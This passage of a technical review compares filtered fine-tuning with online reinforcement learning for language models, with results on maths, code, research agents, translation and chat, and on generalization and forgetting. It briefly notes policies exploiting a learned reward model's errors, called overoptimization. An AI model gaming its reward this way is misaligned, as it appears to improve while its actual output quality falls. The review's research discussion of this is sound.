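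Developers could also collect fresh labels between rounds of filtered fine-tuning. Asghari and colleagues tested a similar schedule for reinforcement learning. They gathered 25,600 new labels at a time, then retrained the reward model and policy from their starting points. This schedule did much better than the offline baseline. They note that shorter intervals work better still, but retraining from the starting points each time then takes too much computation, so their main method updates the existing models instead.

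## Results on different kinds of task

Filtered fine-tuning matches online reinforcement learning on some tasks and performs much worse on others. Three properties of a task explain much of the difference.

The source of the reward matters because a verifier, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however much the policy changes. The starting model's success rate matters because filtering can keep only answers that the model already writes, which leaves little or nothing to keep if the model almost never succeeds. There is also little left to learn if it almost always succeeds. Chance matters when the same answer can get different results. A program usually passes or fails its tests consistently, but the same question can get a helpful reply from one person and a useless one from another, so filtering on a single outcome can keep answers that were merely lucky.

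### Mathematics

Filtering suits maths problems because they usually have a verifier and chance doesn't affect whether a given solution is correct. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared expert iteration with PPO on two sets of school word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. For expert iteration, they sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, removed wrong and duplicate ones, and fine-tuned the original Llama-2 model on the rest. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. Some runs began with SFT on human-written solutions and others with only two worked examples in the prompt. Each table cell gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model, then that of the 13-billion-parameter model.

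| Method | GSM8K, with SFT | GSM8K, no SFT | SVAMP, no SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41%; 48% | 5%; 3% | 6%; 5% |
| Expert iteration | 48%; 53% | 31%; 40% | 58%; 69% |
| Best PPO result | 46%; 51% | 32%; 41% | 44%; 52% |

The gaps on GSM8K are small enough to be due to chance, but expert iteration's lead on SVAMP is too large to be. In the runs with SFT, expert iteration used about ten times as many samples as PPO, though both took about a day. When Havrilla and colleagues cut the samples per problem from 96 to four in the GSM8K runs without SFT, expert iteration needed about as many samples as PPO and lost only a few points of accuracy.

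In the runs with SFT, PPO may have had a worse starting point than expert iteration. PPO continued from the SFT model, while expert iteration went back to the original weights each round, which the researchers found crucial for good results. Four passes of SFT had made the model's solutions less varied. The 7-billion-parameter model was less accurate on its first attempt after two passes than after four (36% versus 41%), but it solved more problems at least once in 96 attempts (76% versus 72%). PPO raised the two-pass model's accuracy to 43%, almost as high as the 44% it reached from the four-pass model.

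Havrilla and colleagues attribute the similar results to a lack of exploration. With SFT, most models of the same size solved nearly the same share of problems within 96 attempts, regardless of training method. The policies mainly became more likely to write solutions they could already find, and filtering is well suited to that. The runs without SFT fit this explanation less well. On GSM8K, either method raised the share of problems that the 13-billion-parameter model solved within 96 attempts from 27% to 83%. Some of that rise may have come from learning the task's format, but the policies clearly learned to solve many problems they had rarely solved before.

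The counting problems in Chaudhry's 2026 test also had a verifier and fixed outcomes, but GRPO beat one round of filtering on them by 8 to 11 percentage points. Chaudhry sorted the test problems by how often the starting model solved them in eight attempts. On the easy ones, every trained model scored between 92% and 97%. On the hard ones, which the starting model had solved at most once, the filtered models scored 23% to 30%, about the same as the starting model's 29%, while GRPO scored between 41% and 58%.

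Filtering failed on hard problems partly because it had so few correct answers to learn from. In the training set of mixed difficulty, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers the filter kept. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, filtering 192 attempts at each keeps about 173 answers to the easy problem and 10 to the hard one. By the formula given earlier, GRPO gives a correct answer a weight of 2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight, but only 0.38 if seven of the eight are correct.

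Havrilla and colleagues may have reduced this imbalance by removing duplicates. Their SFT models wrote only three or four different correct solutions to each training problem in 96 attempts, so an easy problem couldn't supply many more examples than a hard one. Chaudhry also removed exact duplicates, but the filter still kept about 80 answers per problem on average.

GRPO didn't make more problems solvable in Chaudhry's test either. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the starting model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%. Havrilla and colleagues therefore seem right that training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, but some methods do this better than others. GRPO improved reliability much more than one round of filtering did, and three rounds closed only part of the gap. Filtering can do much better when the policy samples new answers throughout training, as in RAFT++,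 which came within a point of GRPO.

### Long reasoning

PCL-Reasoner-V1.5, the maths model described earlier, improved through offline training on one stored batch of right and wrong answers, although long solutions might be expected to favour online training because they give a policy more chances to go wrong and it may need to practise recovering. Lu and colleagues selected problems on which another model's stored solutions averaged at least 32,000 tokens. Training raised the average length of PCL-Reasoner-V1.5's answers from about 22,500 to 30,600 tokens on the 2024 AIME, and from 26,000 to 39,800 on the 2025 AIME. Accuracy improved most on answers longer than 32,000 tokens.

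The comparison with online training is harder to interpret. On the 2024 and 2025 tests, Lu and colleagues' PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 beat Skywork-OR1-32B, which comes from the same Qwen2.5-32B base model and had online training, by 8.7 and 12.3 percentage points. But it was already 3.5 and 10.9 points ahead before its offline stage, so most of its lead on the 2025 test came from SFT. The SFT data was 666,000 worked solutions by a version of DeepSeek-R1, whose own training included online reinforcement learning.

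The gains from the offline stage are also uncertain, because each AIME set has only 30 problems. An improvement of 5.2 percentage points equals about one and a half more problems solved, and 1.4 points equals less than half a problem. Lu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem, which makes the score on these problems more precise but doesn't make up for having so few of them.

Tian and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that maths doesn't require constant sampling. In it, four rounds of sampling usually did as well as GRPO with frequent refreshes.

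### Programming

Programming tasks also have a verifier, since developers can test the code, but the starting model's success rate varies widely. In *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid depending on the model's own successes by training on human-written programs. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on CodeNet, a large collection of correct and incorrect solutions to programming problems.

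For each problem, the study used groups of four programs, each group with at least one correct and one incorrect program. A program got a reward of 1 if it passed every test, −0.1 if it failed a test, and −1 if it didn't compile. The study then used RLOO, the form of REINFORCE described earlier, though one version used GRPO's advantage formula instead. This is offline reinforcement learning with positive and negative weights. The SFT runs are the closest thing in the study to filtering.

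The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on its first attempt. The first three columns come from APPS+, which groups problems by difficulty. MBPP is a set of simple Python tasks.

| Training method | Introductory | Interview | Competition | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 7.0% | 1.4% | 64.4% |
| SFT | 9.2% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 63.2% |
| Offline RLOO | 7.0% | 10.3% | 2.1% | 64.4% |
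| Offline RLOO, GRPO advantage | 7.7% | 12.1% | 2.7% | 64.0% |

SFT was best on introductory problems, while the version with GRPO's advantage was best on interview and competition problems. With ten attempts at each competition problem, that version solved 11.5%, compared with 8.2% for the untrained model and 6.3% for SFT. None of the methods improved the 7-billion-parameter model on MBPP, where it already did well.

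Wu and colleagues report an 88% relative improvement on competition problems, but the absolute gain is small, from 1.4% to 2.7%. They trained each model on a single GPU and did little tuning, so a better-tuned SFT run might have changed the ranking of the methods.

The 0.5-billion model initially solved 0.06% of APPS+ interview problems. RLOO raised this to 0.12%, while SFT raised it to 1.87%. Replacing each advantage with its exponential raised it to 2.15%. Because exponentials are always positive, this method imitates every program to some extent but gives correct ones more weight. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models need rewards on a different scale. Another possibility is that a model this weak first needs examples to copy, because pushing it away from bad programs doesn't show it how to write good ones.

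Wu and colleagues didn't run an online method. In Zhoubian and colleagues' coding comparison, GRPO beat offline DPO training on filtered samples. The best results came from using stored programs to make hard problems easier and then training online, which addresses a low starting success rate.

### Research agents

A research agent searches the web, reads pages and combines what it finds, often over ten or more steps. Online training is expensive because every attempt involves live searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO for 50 training steps on an 8-billion-parameter agent and spent about $350 on searches. Each training step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs.

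The researchers trained OffSeeker, another agent of the same size, entirely offline. Stronger models attempted the research tasks, and the researchers kept about 33,000 successful attempts for SFT. The agent then made several attempts at each task, a language model scored them, and the researchers used DPO to train the agent on 21,000 pairs of better and worse attempts. The first stage is filtered fine-tuning on other models' answers, and the second is preference-only training.

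Zhou and colleagues compared OffSeeker with published agents, including WebExplorer-8B, which had online training. They tested WebExplorer themselves.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT only | OffSeeker, SFT and DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
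| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

OffSeeker scored higher on three benchmarks and WebExplorer on the other three, including both versions of BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find hard-to-find facts. The agents were trained on different data, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of online training.

Comparing scores for the same agent before and after online training is more informative, but the effect varies a lot. WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, improved from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, while DeepDive, with 9 billion parameters, fell from 15.7 to 15.1. OffSeeker gained 2.4 points from DPO, so online training can improve an agent much more than DPO did here, but it doesn't always.

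Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's search cost as zero, but that figure covers only training and leaves out the live searches needed to collect the attempts. Tasks of this kind took about 11 tool calls on average, so 33,000 attempts would need about 370,000 calls. If all of those were searches, they would cost about $370 at the price used in the paper, not counting discarded attempts. The real advantage is that other developers can reuse the attempts for free, because Zhou and colleagues published them.

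### When an answer can succeed by luck

Web searches introduce chance because pages change and tools fail. An agent can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. So besides checking the final answer, Zhou and colleagues had a language model reject attempts in which the agent invented search results, made logical errors or kept to an assumption after finding evidence against it.

Filtering answers by score alone can make a policy worse when outcomes are random. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give either of two answers. The steady answer always scores 0.8, while the risky one scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the policy's average score is 0.65. A threshold of 0.9 removes every steady answer and keeps only the risky answers that scored 1. A policy that perfectly imitates the kept answers will always give the risky answer, and its average score will fall to 0.5.

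The argument that ReST's thresholds raise the average score depends on the same answer always getting the same score. When scores vary, choosing the highest-scoring answer doesn't solve the problem, and drawing more samples makes it worse. Best-of-4 selects the risky answer 69% of the time, and best-of-32 almost always does.

Online reinforcement learning comes to favour the steady answer in this example if it samples enough outcomes. With the policy's average of 0.65 as the baseline, the steady answer always has an advantage of 0.15. The risky answer has an advantage of 0.35 when it succeeds and −0.65 when it fails, which averages −0.15. Individual updates may still favour the risky answer.

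Random outcomes do less harm if success is yes or no. If the policy writes two answers equally often, and one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 50%, the first makes up 62% of the answers that pass the filter. The problem doesn't arise with a fixed reward model that scores each finished answer once, because the same text always gets the same score. Where outcomes are graded and random, a developer could try each answer several times and filter on its average score.

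*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) tested filtering on tasks with noisy rewards. Its method, ILQL, learns from a fixed dataset to predict how much reward will follow each possible token. When generating text, it raises the probability of tokens with higher predicted reward. Each prediction is an average over many examples, so a few lucky outcomes should have little effect.

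The first task was to write replies on Reddit, with a reward of 0 for a harmless reply, −5 for a moderately toxic one and −10 for a toxic one. In the second, a reply earned 10 points if its votes were positive and 0 otherwise. One model was trained on real votes and another on a network's predictions, and the same network was used to score the results. In the third task, the model asked questions about a hidden picture and lost a point for every turn in which the picture's identity remained unclear. A harder version also penalized questions that drew a "yes" or "no".

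| Method | Toxicity | Votes, real | Votes, predicted | Picture questions | With yes/no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all data | −3.51 | 4.87 | 4.87 | −5.25 | −10.85 |
| SFT on filtered data | −0.74 | 7.06 | 7.86 | −5.07 | −7.48 |
| ILQL | 0.0 | 9.83 | 10.0 | −5.21 | −5.57 |

Filtering did as well as ILQL on the ordinary picture questions, where the human examples were already nearly ideal, but fell behind when the examples suited the reward poorly. Filtering must keep or reject a whole conversation, while a method that predicts later rewards can learn a good opening from one conversation and a good follow-up from another.

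Luck doesn't explain most of the gap between filtering and ILQL on Reddit. Using predicted votes removes the randomness, since the network always gives the same reply the same score, but this improved filtering by only 0.8 points and left it 2.1 points behind ILQL. Snell and colleagues also filtered replies that people had written, not the model's own samples, and trained GPT-2 small, a very small model even in 2022. Their results show that filtering can fall behind another offline method, but include no comparison with online training.

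### Translation

Translation developers often use learned quality scores as rewards. A translation gets the same score every time, and modern models already translate common languages well. These conditions should suit offline methods if the score is reliable.

*M2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a quality model can score an incomplete translation above a complete one. In one example, a 9-billion-parameter model ended a Chinese translation with the English word "evacuated". The quality model gave this translation 80 out of 100 and a complete translation by GPT-4o-mini 74. The researchers therefore had a language model check whether each translation preserved the full meaning and lowered the score if it didn't.

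M2PO uses eight translations of each of about 20,000 source texts, four from the 9-billion-parameter model and four from GPT-4o-mini. It ranks the eight by score and, rather than filtering them, forms four pairs for preference training, matching the best with the worst, the second-best with the second-worst, and so on. The loss is related to DPO's, with an added SFT term.

The table compares M2PO with GRPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes probability ratios for whole answers instead of individual tokens. XCOMET is another learned measure of translation quality.

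| Method | XCOMET | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.16 | |
| SFT on the top-ranked translations | 87.79 | not reported |
| GRPO | 89.15 | 8 |
| GSPO | 89.28 | 8 |
| M2PO, no translations from GPT-4o-mini | 89.16 | not reported |
| M2PO | 89.67 | 1 |

The offline method, M2PO, matched the online ones in an eighth of the training time. But its half-point lead over GRPO may come from GPT-4o-mini's translations, because M2PO only tied with GRPO when it learned from its own. That version also used a different model to check meaning, so the comparison isn't exact. The time saving seems to leave out data preparation, although Wang and colleagues spent only about $13 on GPT-4o-mini for that.

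SFT on the top-ranked translations, the closest method here to filtering, improved results only a quarter as much as M2PO did. Learning from worse answers as well as better ones made a large difference, as it did in RSO's tests on summaries and dialogue. One round may also have been too few, since ReST improved considerably with repeated rounds in its translation experiments.

Online training helps more in languages that the model handles badly. In *PEGRL*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO on several language pairs. Ordinary GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's XCOMET score from 45.9 to 61.3 on English to Finnish, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's score from 64.5 to 67.2 on English to Chinese. The models differ in size as well as starting quality, so the comparison is only suggestive.

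PEGRL also has the model revise its own drafts, which raised the Finnish score to 69.4. In a smaller experiment, Shen and colleagues compared revising the policy's latest drafts with revising a fixed set collected beforehand. Using the latest drafts gave clearly better results on one learned quality measure and slightly better results on overlap with human translations. Both versions used GRPO, so the comparison supports using fresh data but doesn't test filtering.

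### Open-ended dialogue and writing

Requests for advice, explanations or stories usually have no verifier, so developers rely on learned rewards. A capable model almost always writes something usable, and training aims to improve its answers. Fresh samples may matter more here than in maths because no answer is simply correct. As the policy improves, its old best answers become ordinary, but the reward model can still rank the new ones.

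Lanchantin and colleagues found that GRPO beat offline DPO by about 20 percentage points on AlpacaEval but only about four on MATH500. Kim and colleagues' 2026 chat results also favoured fresh samples, while *CroCo*'s multilingual results from the same year favoured offline DPO.

All three studies used DPO as the offline method. The direct tests of filtering against PPO date from 2023, and their results conflict. People preferred RAFT's dialogue to PPO's, but in AlpacaFarm they preferred PPO's answers to instructions. Havrilla and colleagues suggested that PPO does better with learned rewards than on maths because clipping and the KL penalty limit overoptimization. However, part of the evidence they cited was ReST, which got higher rewards than PPO. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. A stronger reason to expect PPO to do well on instructions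 is that it keeps learning from new answers, while AlpacaFarm's filtering stopped after one round.

### Outcomes by task type

The table includes earlier comparisons where they help to fill gaps.

| Task | Reward source | Methods compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Verifier | Expert iteration and PPO (Havrilla and colleagues) | About equal on GSM8K; expert iteration well ahead on SVAMP |
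| Counting problems | Verifier | One round of filtering and GRPO (Chaudhry) | GRPO 8 to 11 points ahead, mainly on hard problems |
| Maths with frequent sampling | Verifier | RAFT++ and GRPO (Xiong, Yao and colleagues) | Within a point of each other |
| Maths with long reasoning | Check against known answers | Offline training with positive and negative rewards, before and after (Lu and colleagues) | Gains of 5.2 and 1.4 points; no online run |
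| Programming | Tests | SFT and offline RLOO on human-written code (Wu and colleagues) | SFT better on introductory problems, RLOO with GRPO's advantage on harder ones; no online run |
| Programming | Tests | DPO on filtered samples and GRPO (Zhoubian and colleagues) | GRPO ahead, 0.590 to 0.526 |
| Web research | Language model's judgement | SFT then DPO, and a published online agent (Zhou and colleagues) | Three benchmarks each; different training data |
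| Reddit replies and picture questions | Votes, toxicity ratings and game scores | Filtering and ILQL (Snell and colleagues) | ILQL ahead except where the data was already nearly ideal; no online run |
| Translation | Learned | Preference pairs and GRPO (Wang and colleagues) | Preference pairs half a point ahead, or level without GPT-4o-mini's translations |
| Translation | Learned | ReST and PPO (Gulcehre and colleagues) | ReST ahead of a weak PPO run |
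| Dialogue | Learned | RAFT and PPO (Dong and colleagues) | RAFT ahead |
| Instructions | Learned | One round of filtering and PPO (Dubois and colleagues) | PPO ahead |
| Chat | Learned | Offline DPO and GRPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) | GRPO 20 points ahead on AlpacaEval |

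## Transfer to other tasks, prompts and models

Training on one set of prompts can improve a model on similar prompts, help or harm it on other tasks, and weaken abilities it already had. Developers may also want to reuse the samples or the reward model to train a different model. Online reinforcement learning is reputed to generalize better and cause less forgetting than SFT, but most of the evidence comes from SFT on answers written by people or other models. Filtered fine-tuning uses answers that the policy wrote itself. In experiments that used the policy's own answers, filtered fine-tuning caused more forgetting than online training when the answers came from a single old batch, and about as little when they were fresh.

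### New prompts of the same kind

Repeated filtering can overfit the training prompts. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Beyond Human Data* with ReST-EM, a form of expert iteration for tasks with a verifier. In each round, the policy wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition maths problems, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory coding problems. The researchers kept at most ten correct answers per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate, and used them to fine-tune Google's PaLM 2 models.

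Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily from round to round, but accuracy on new problems didn't. In maths, most of the gain came in the first round. In coding, the second round made the model worse, probably because it had only a third as many training problems.

Three rounds on the maths problems still gave slightly higher accuracy (41.9%) than one round with three times as many solutions per problem (40.3%). This difference could partly be noise, since accuracy dipped slightly in another test when the researchers doubled the number of training problems from 2,000 to 4,000.

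Chaudhry tested GRPO and filtering on harder counting problems, with wider number ranges and more steps than any in training. The starting model solved 25% of them, models trained with one round of filtering solved 26% to 29%, and the GRPO models solved 31% to 34%. But between a quarter and a half of the GRPO models' answers hit the length limit and counted as wrong, compared with 10% to 15% for filtering. Chaudhry therefore drew no conclusion about which method generalized better.

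In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used test prompts that differed more from the training prompts. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles, with GPT-4 as the judge. Best-of-16 sampling did best on both kinds of text, followed by PPO and then SFT. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so PPO's advantage over SFT stayed about the same.

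Kirk and colleagues tested instruction following with the models from AlpacaFarm. PPO outperformed best-of-16 and SFT on every test. All three methods generalized about equally well to a moderately different set of prompts. On prompts that required several steps in sequence, PPO lost much less of its performance than the other two.

These results provide little evidence about filtered fine-tuning. The SFT models learned from reference answers, which Reddit users wrote for the summarization task and Davinci003 wrote for the instruction-following task. Best-of-16 picked answers at inference time, and AlpacaFarm had already shown that fine-tuning on such answers can lose most of the gain.

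### Variety of answers

PPO's summaries were better but less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording, meaning and logic. The PPO model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's in wording and meaning, though not in logic. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Best-of-16 didn't make summaries of different posts more alike, which suggests that the reward model alone didn't cause this effect and PPO's training did.

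Raising the KL penalty reduced both quality and variety, even though it keeps the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a more successful approach that rewards novelty as well as quality. On Reddit summaries, it increased variety by an average of 18% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

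Filtering doesn't necessarily reduce useful variety. After ReST-EM training, PaLM 2-L was more likely than the starting model to solve a problem at least once for every number of attempts that Singh and colleagues tried, although the gap was usually largest with one attempt. If training had made the model repeat a few solutions, this advantage should have vanished with many attempts. With the most common answer among 64 samples, accuracy on maths was 48.8% for the trained model and 44.0% for the starting model.

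GRPO can make a model stop finding solutions it used to find. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual problems during training and finds that the policy gets worse at some while improving at others. Mixing earlier successful answers back into training better preserved the share of problems solved within many attempts and led to higher final rewards in maths and coding. Here too, stored, filtered answers improved online training.

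### Other tasks

ReST-EM's gains transferred to similar tasks. Training on competition maths improved PaLM 2's accuracy on the easier school problems in GSM8K. On the 2023 Hungarian high-school maths final, which the researchers graded by hand, the trained PaLM 2-L outperformed every other model tested except GPT-4. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks, neither maths nor code training caused a major drop in performance, and the maths-trained model scored higher than the starting model when both wrote out their reasoning.

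Part of this success came from restarting from the original model in every round. ReST-EM fine-tunes that model each time and uses the latest policy only to write the training answers, while ReST continues training the previous round's policy. In Singh and colleagues' comparison on code, the two approaches did about equally well on new problems from the training benchmark, but restarting gave much better results on HumanEval, a separate set of Python tasks.

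Restarting can remove the side effects of earlier rounds, such as changes to the weights that don't help with the task but harm other abilities. It can't undo the effect of selection, because the answers still come from a policy that those rounds have shaped. Further rounds of code training also lowered HumanEval scores even with restarts. The study had no online arm, so it shows that filtering can transfer well, but not whether it transfers as well as reinforcement learning.

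The best-known comparison of the two is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). One of its tasks was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was street navigation, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. In both tasks, the prompt stated the rule. The researchers gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some SFT, then either PPO or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

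| Test with the changed rule | Starting model | PPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The SFT model whose performance collapsed was imitating expert answers, not its own correct ones. The PPO policy could also try again after seeing the verifier's comments. In the text card game, allowing ten attempts raised accuracy under the new rule by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points when only one was allowed. Much of what Chu and colleagues observed may therefore reflect practice at correcting mistakes. However, SFT still generalized badly when they included errors and the verifier's comments in its training data.

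*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes SFT's poor generalization to the training prompts. If every prompt states the same rule, a model can do well in training by ignoring the rule and learning the usual answer. Varying the instructions removes that shortcut, and adding worked reasoning helps with harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks.

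*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reached a similar conclusion by varying the amount of data. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on 12 other reasoning benchmarks. GRPO raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse, but GRPO had used eight answers per problem. When SFT used as many correct answers as GRPO had found, about 39,000, it came close to GRPO. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total number GRPO had used, brought SFT level with GRPO.

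Hou and colleagues suggest that imitating wrong answers, surprisingly, helps because these answers still contain useful steps. They also found that larger datasets covered more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and that the trained models used those methods more often on the other benchmarks.

The SFT answers came from the stronger model Qwen3-14B and from the policy already trained with GRPO. Using the second source is closer to filtered fine-tuning, but it requires running GRPO first. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on the benefits of online training, but it does not establish whether filtering the starting model's answers would produce them.

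The benchmark scores also need care. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, guessing would score about 10%.

| Model | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.2 |
| GRPO | 45.7 |
| SFT, one answer per problem from the GRPO policy | 19.4 |
| SFT, one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B | 1.1 |

A score of 1.1 is far below what guessing would achieve, so the model probably failed to give answers in a form the scoring program could read. GRPO's gain on this benchmark alone accounts for about three of its ten points of average improvement, so some of the apparent improvement in reasoning on new tasks may just be better formatting.

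### Whether older abilities survive

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can make it worse at old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings for both GRPO and SFT, and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. Those abilities barely changed with GRPO but declined with SFT, most sharply after maths training.

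The SFT data came from DeepSeek-R1 for maths and GPT-4o for science. In another experiment on science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled answers from the current policy and trained only on the correct ones. This is RAFT-style filtering with fresh samples at every step, and it preserved older abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from both right and wrong outside answers forgot about as much as SFT. The source of the answers therefore affected forgetting, and training on wrong answers didn't prevent it.

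Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and a policy that learns from its own answers finds one close to its initial behavior. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers the other 50%.

| Training data | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own correct answers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
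| Outside answers that always use B | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

Both policies are always right, but the second has moved much further from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among policies that are always correct, keeping only the starting model's correct answers gives the smallest possible KL divergence from that model. This minimum is 0.69 when the starting model succeeds half the time and 4.6 when it succeeds once in a hundred, so learning hard problems requires more change even when the model trains on its own answers.

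To test whether this distance causes forgetting, they trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. KL divergence on the new task predicted 96% of the variation in forgetting. SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the language models, KL divergence predicted 71% of the variation.

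In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested filtered fine-tuning more directly. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured how much accuracy the models lost on other tasks, including two safety tests. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points.

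| Trained task | SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's correct answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2; 27.8 | 17.8; 7.7 | 18.4; 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1; 38.5 | 8.6; −0.1 | 14.6; −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5; 36.4 | 7.5; −0.8 | 60.4; −0.5 |

Another version of SFT used correct answers that the model had generated before training. This is one round of filtered fine-tuning, and it still caused considerably more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. Lowering the learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain, even with more passes over the data.

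When Chen, Razin and colleagues had the policy write new answers at the start of each pass, SFT on those answers forgot little or nothing compared with GRPO. It also matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers. This is the most relevant evidence here, but it is less well established than the basic difference between SFT and GRPO because they tested it on only two Qwen models and two tasks. Expert iteration with frequent rounds seems to keep most of the protection against forgetting that online training gives.

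Their results only partly support the KL explanation. Distance from the starting model didn't always predict forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

ReST-EM's results on Big-Bench Hard look better than this study would suggest, since Singh and colleagues also trained on large stored batches. This may be because they started from pretrained models and tested reasoning, while Chen, Razin and colleagues started from models that had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour in particular. A developer who filters for maths ability should therefore test refusals as well as reasoning.

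Online training doesn't fully prevent forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that GRPO causes less forgetting than SFT when a model learns a series of visual tasks, but the forgetting is still significant. The language-model experiments above used verifiers rather than learned reward models, and a policy trained on a learned reward model may drift further as it exploits the reward model's errors. The InstructGPT project had already found that RLHF could reduce performance on other tasks.

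### Reusing samples for another model

Stored answers can train models other than the one that wrote them, which is a practical advantage of filtering. In the RAFT project, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small, fairly weak model, on filtered answers from LLaMA-7B. Its reward reached 0.739, compared with 0.210 when it learned from its own answers. A weak model may write too few good answers to learn much from them, even after filtering.

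Singh and colleagues found the same with maths. The smaller PaLM 2-S improved more when trained on PaLM 2-L's correct solutions than when trained on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the training problems. Even one solution per problem from the larger model worked better than human-written solutions.

Training on another model's answers can cause forgetting, though. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3, a Google model, than in Qwen3-14B, whose own answers resemble those of the larger Qwen model. The paper argues that reinforcement learning strengthens every successful strategy the model already has, while SFT strengthens only those in the examples. But SFT on another model's answers doesn't always transfer badly, since the Qwen model trained this way also beat the reinforcement learning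 models on a hard science test.

Mixing sources may be a good compromise. With one answer per problem, Hou and colleagues got their best SFT results from a mixture of 70% GRPO-policy answers and 30% Qwen3-14B answers. With the larger dataset, the best mixture they tried had 90% GRPO-policy answers, and it generalized better than GRPO itself. In both mixtures, most answers came from a policy closely related to the model being trained.

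### Reusing reward models

A reward model can work on a new task if people judge outputs on both tasks by similar standards. The reward model that Kirk and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries matched human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit and 71.6% of the time on news articles. People agree with one another less about news summaries, which may account for almost all of the drop. The small loss in accuracy helps explain why best-of-16 still worked on news.

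Using a reward model with a different policy is riskier, particularly for online training. In *RewardBench 2*, mismatched reward models performed worse in PPO but not in best-of-n. Low reward variance on the new policy's answers can slow online training but does not affect filtering by rank.

The same concern applies across languages, because a reward model may have learned to favor features of its original language that don't indicate quality in another. Biases in the reward model seem to have limited online DPO's performance in *CroCo*'s multilingual experiments. Before reusing a reward model in another language, a developer can have native speakers compare a few hundred pairs of the new policy's answers and check how often the reward model agrees with them.
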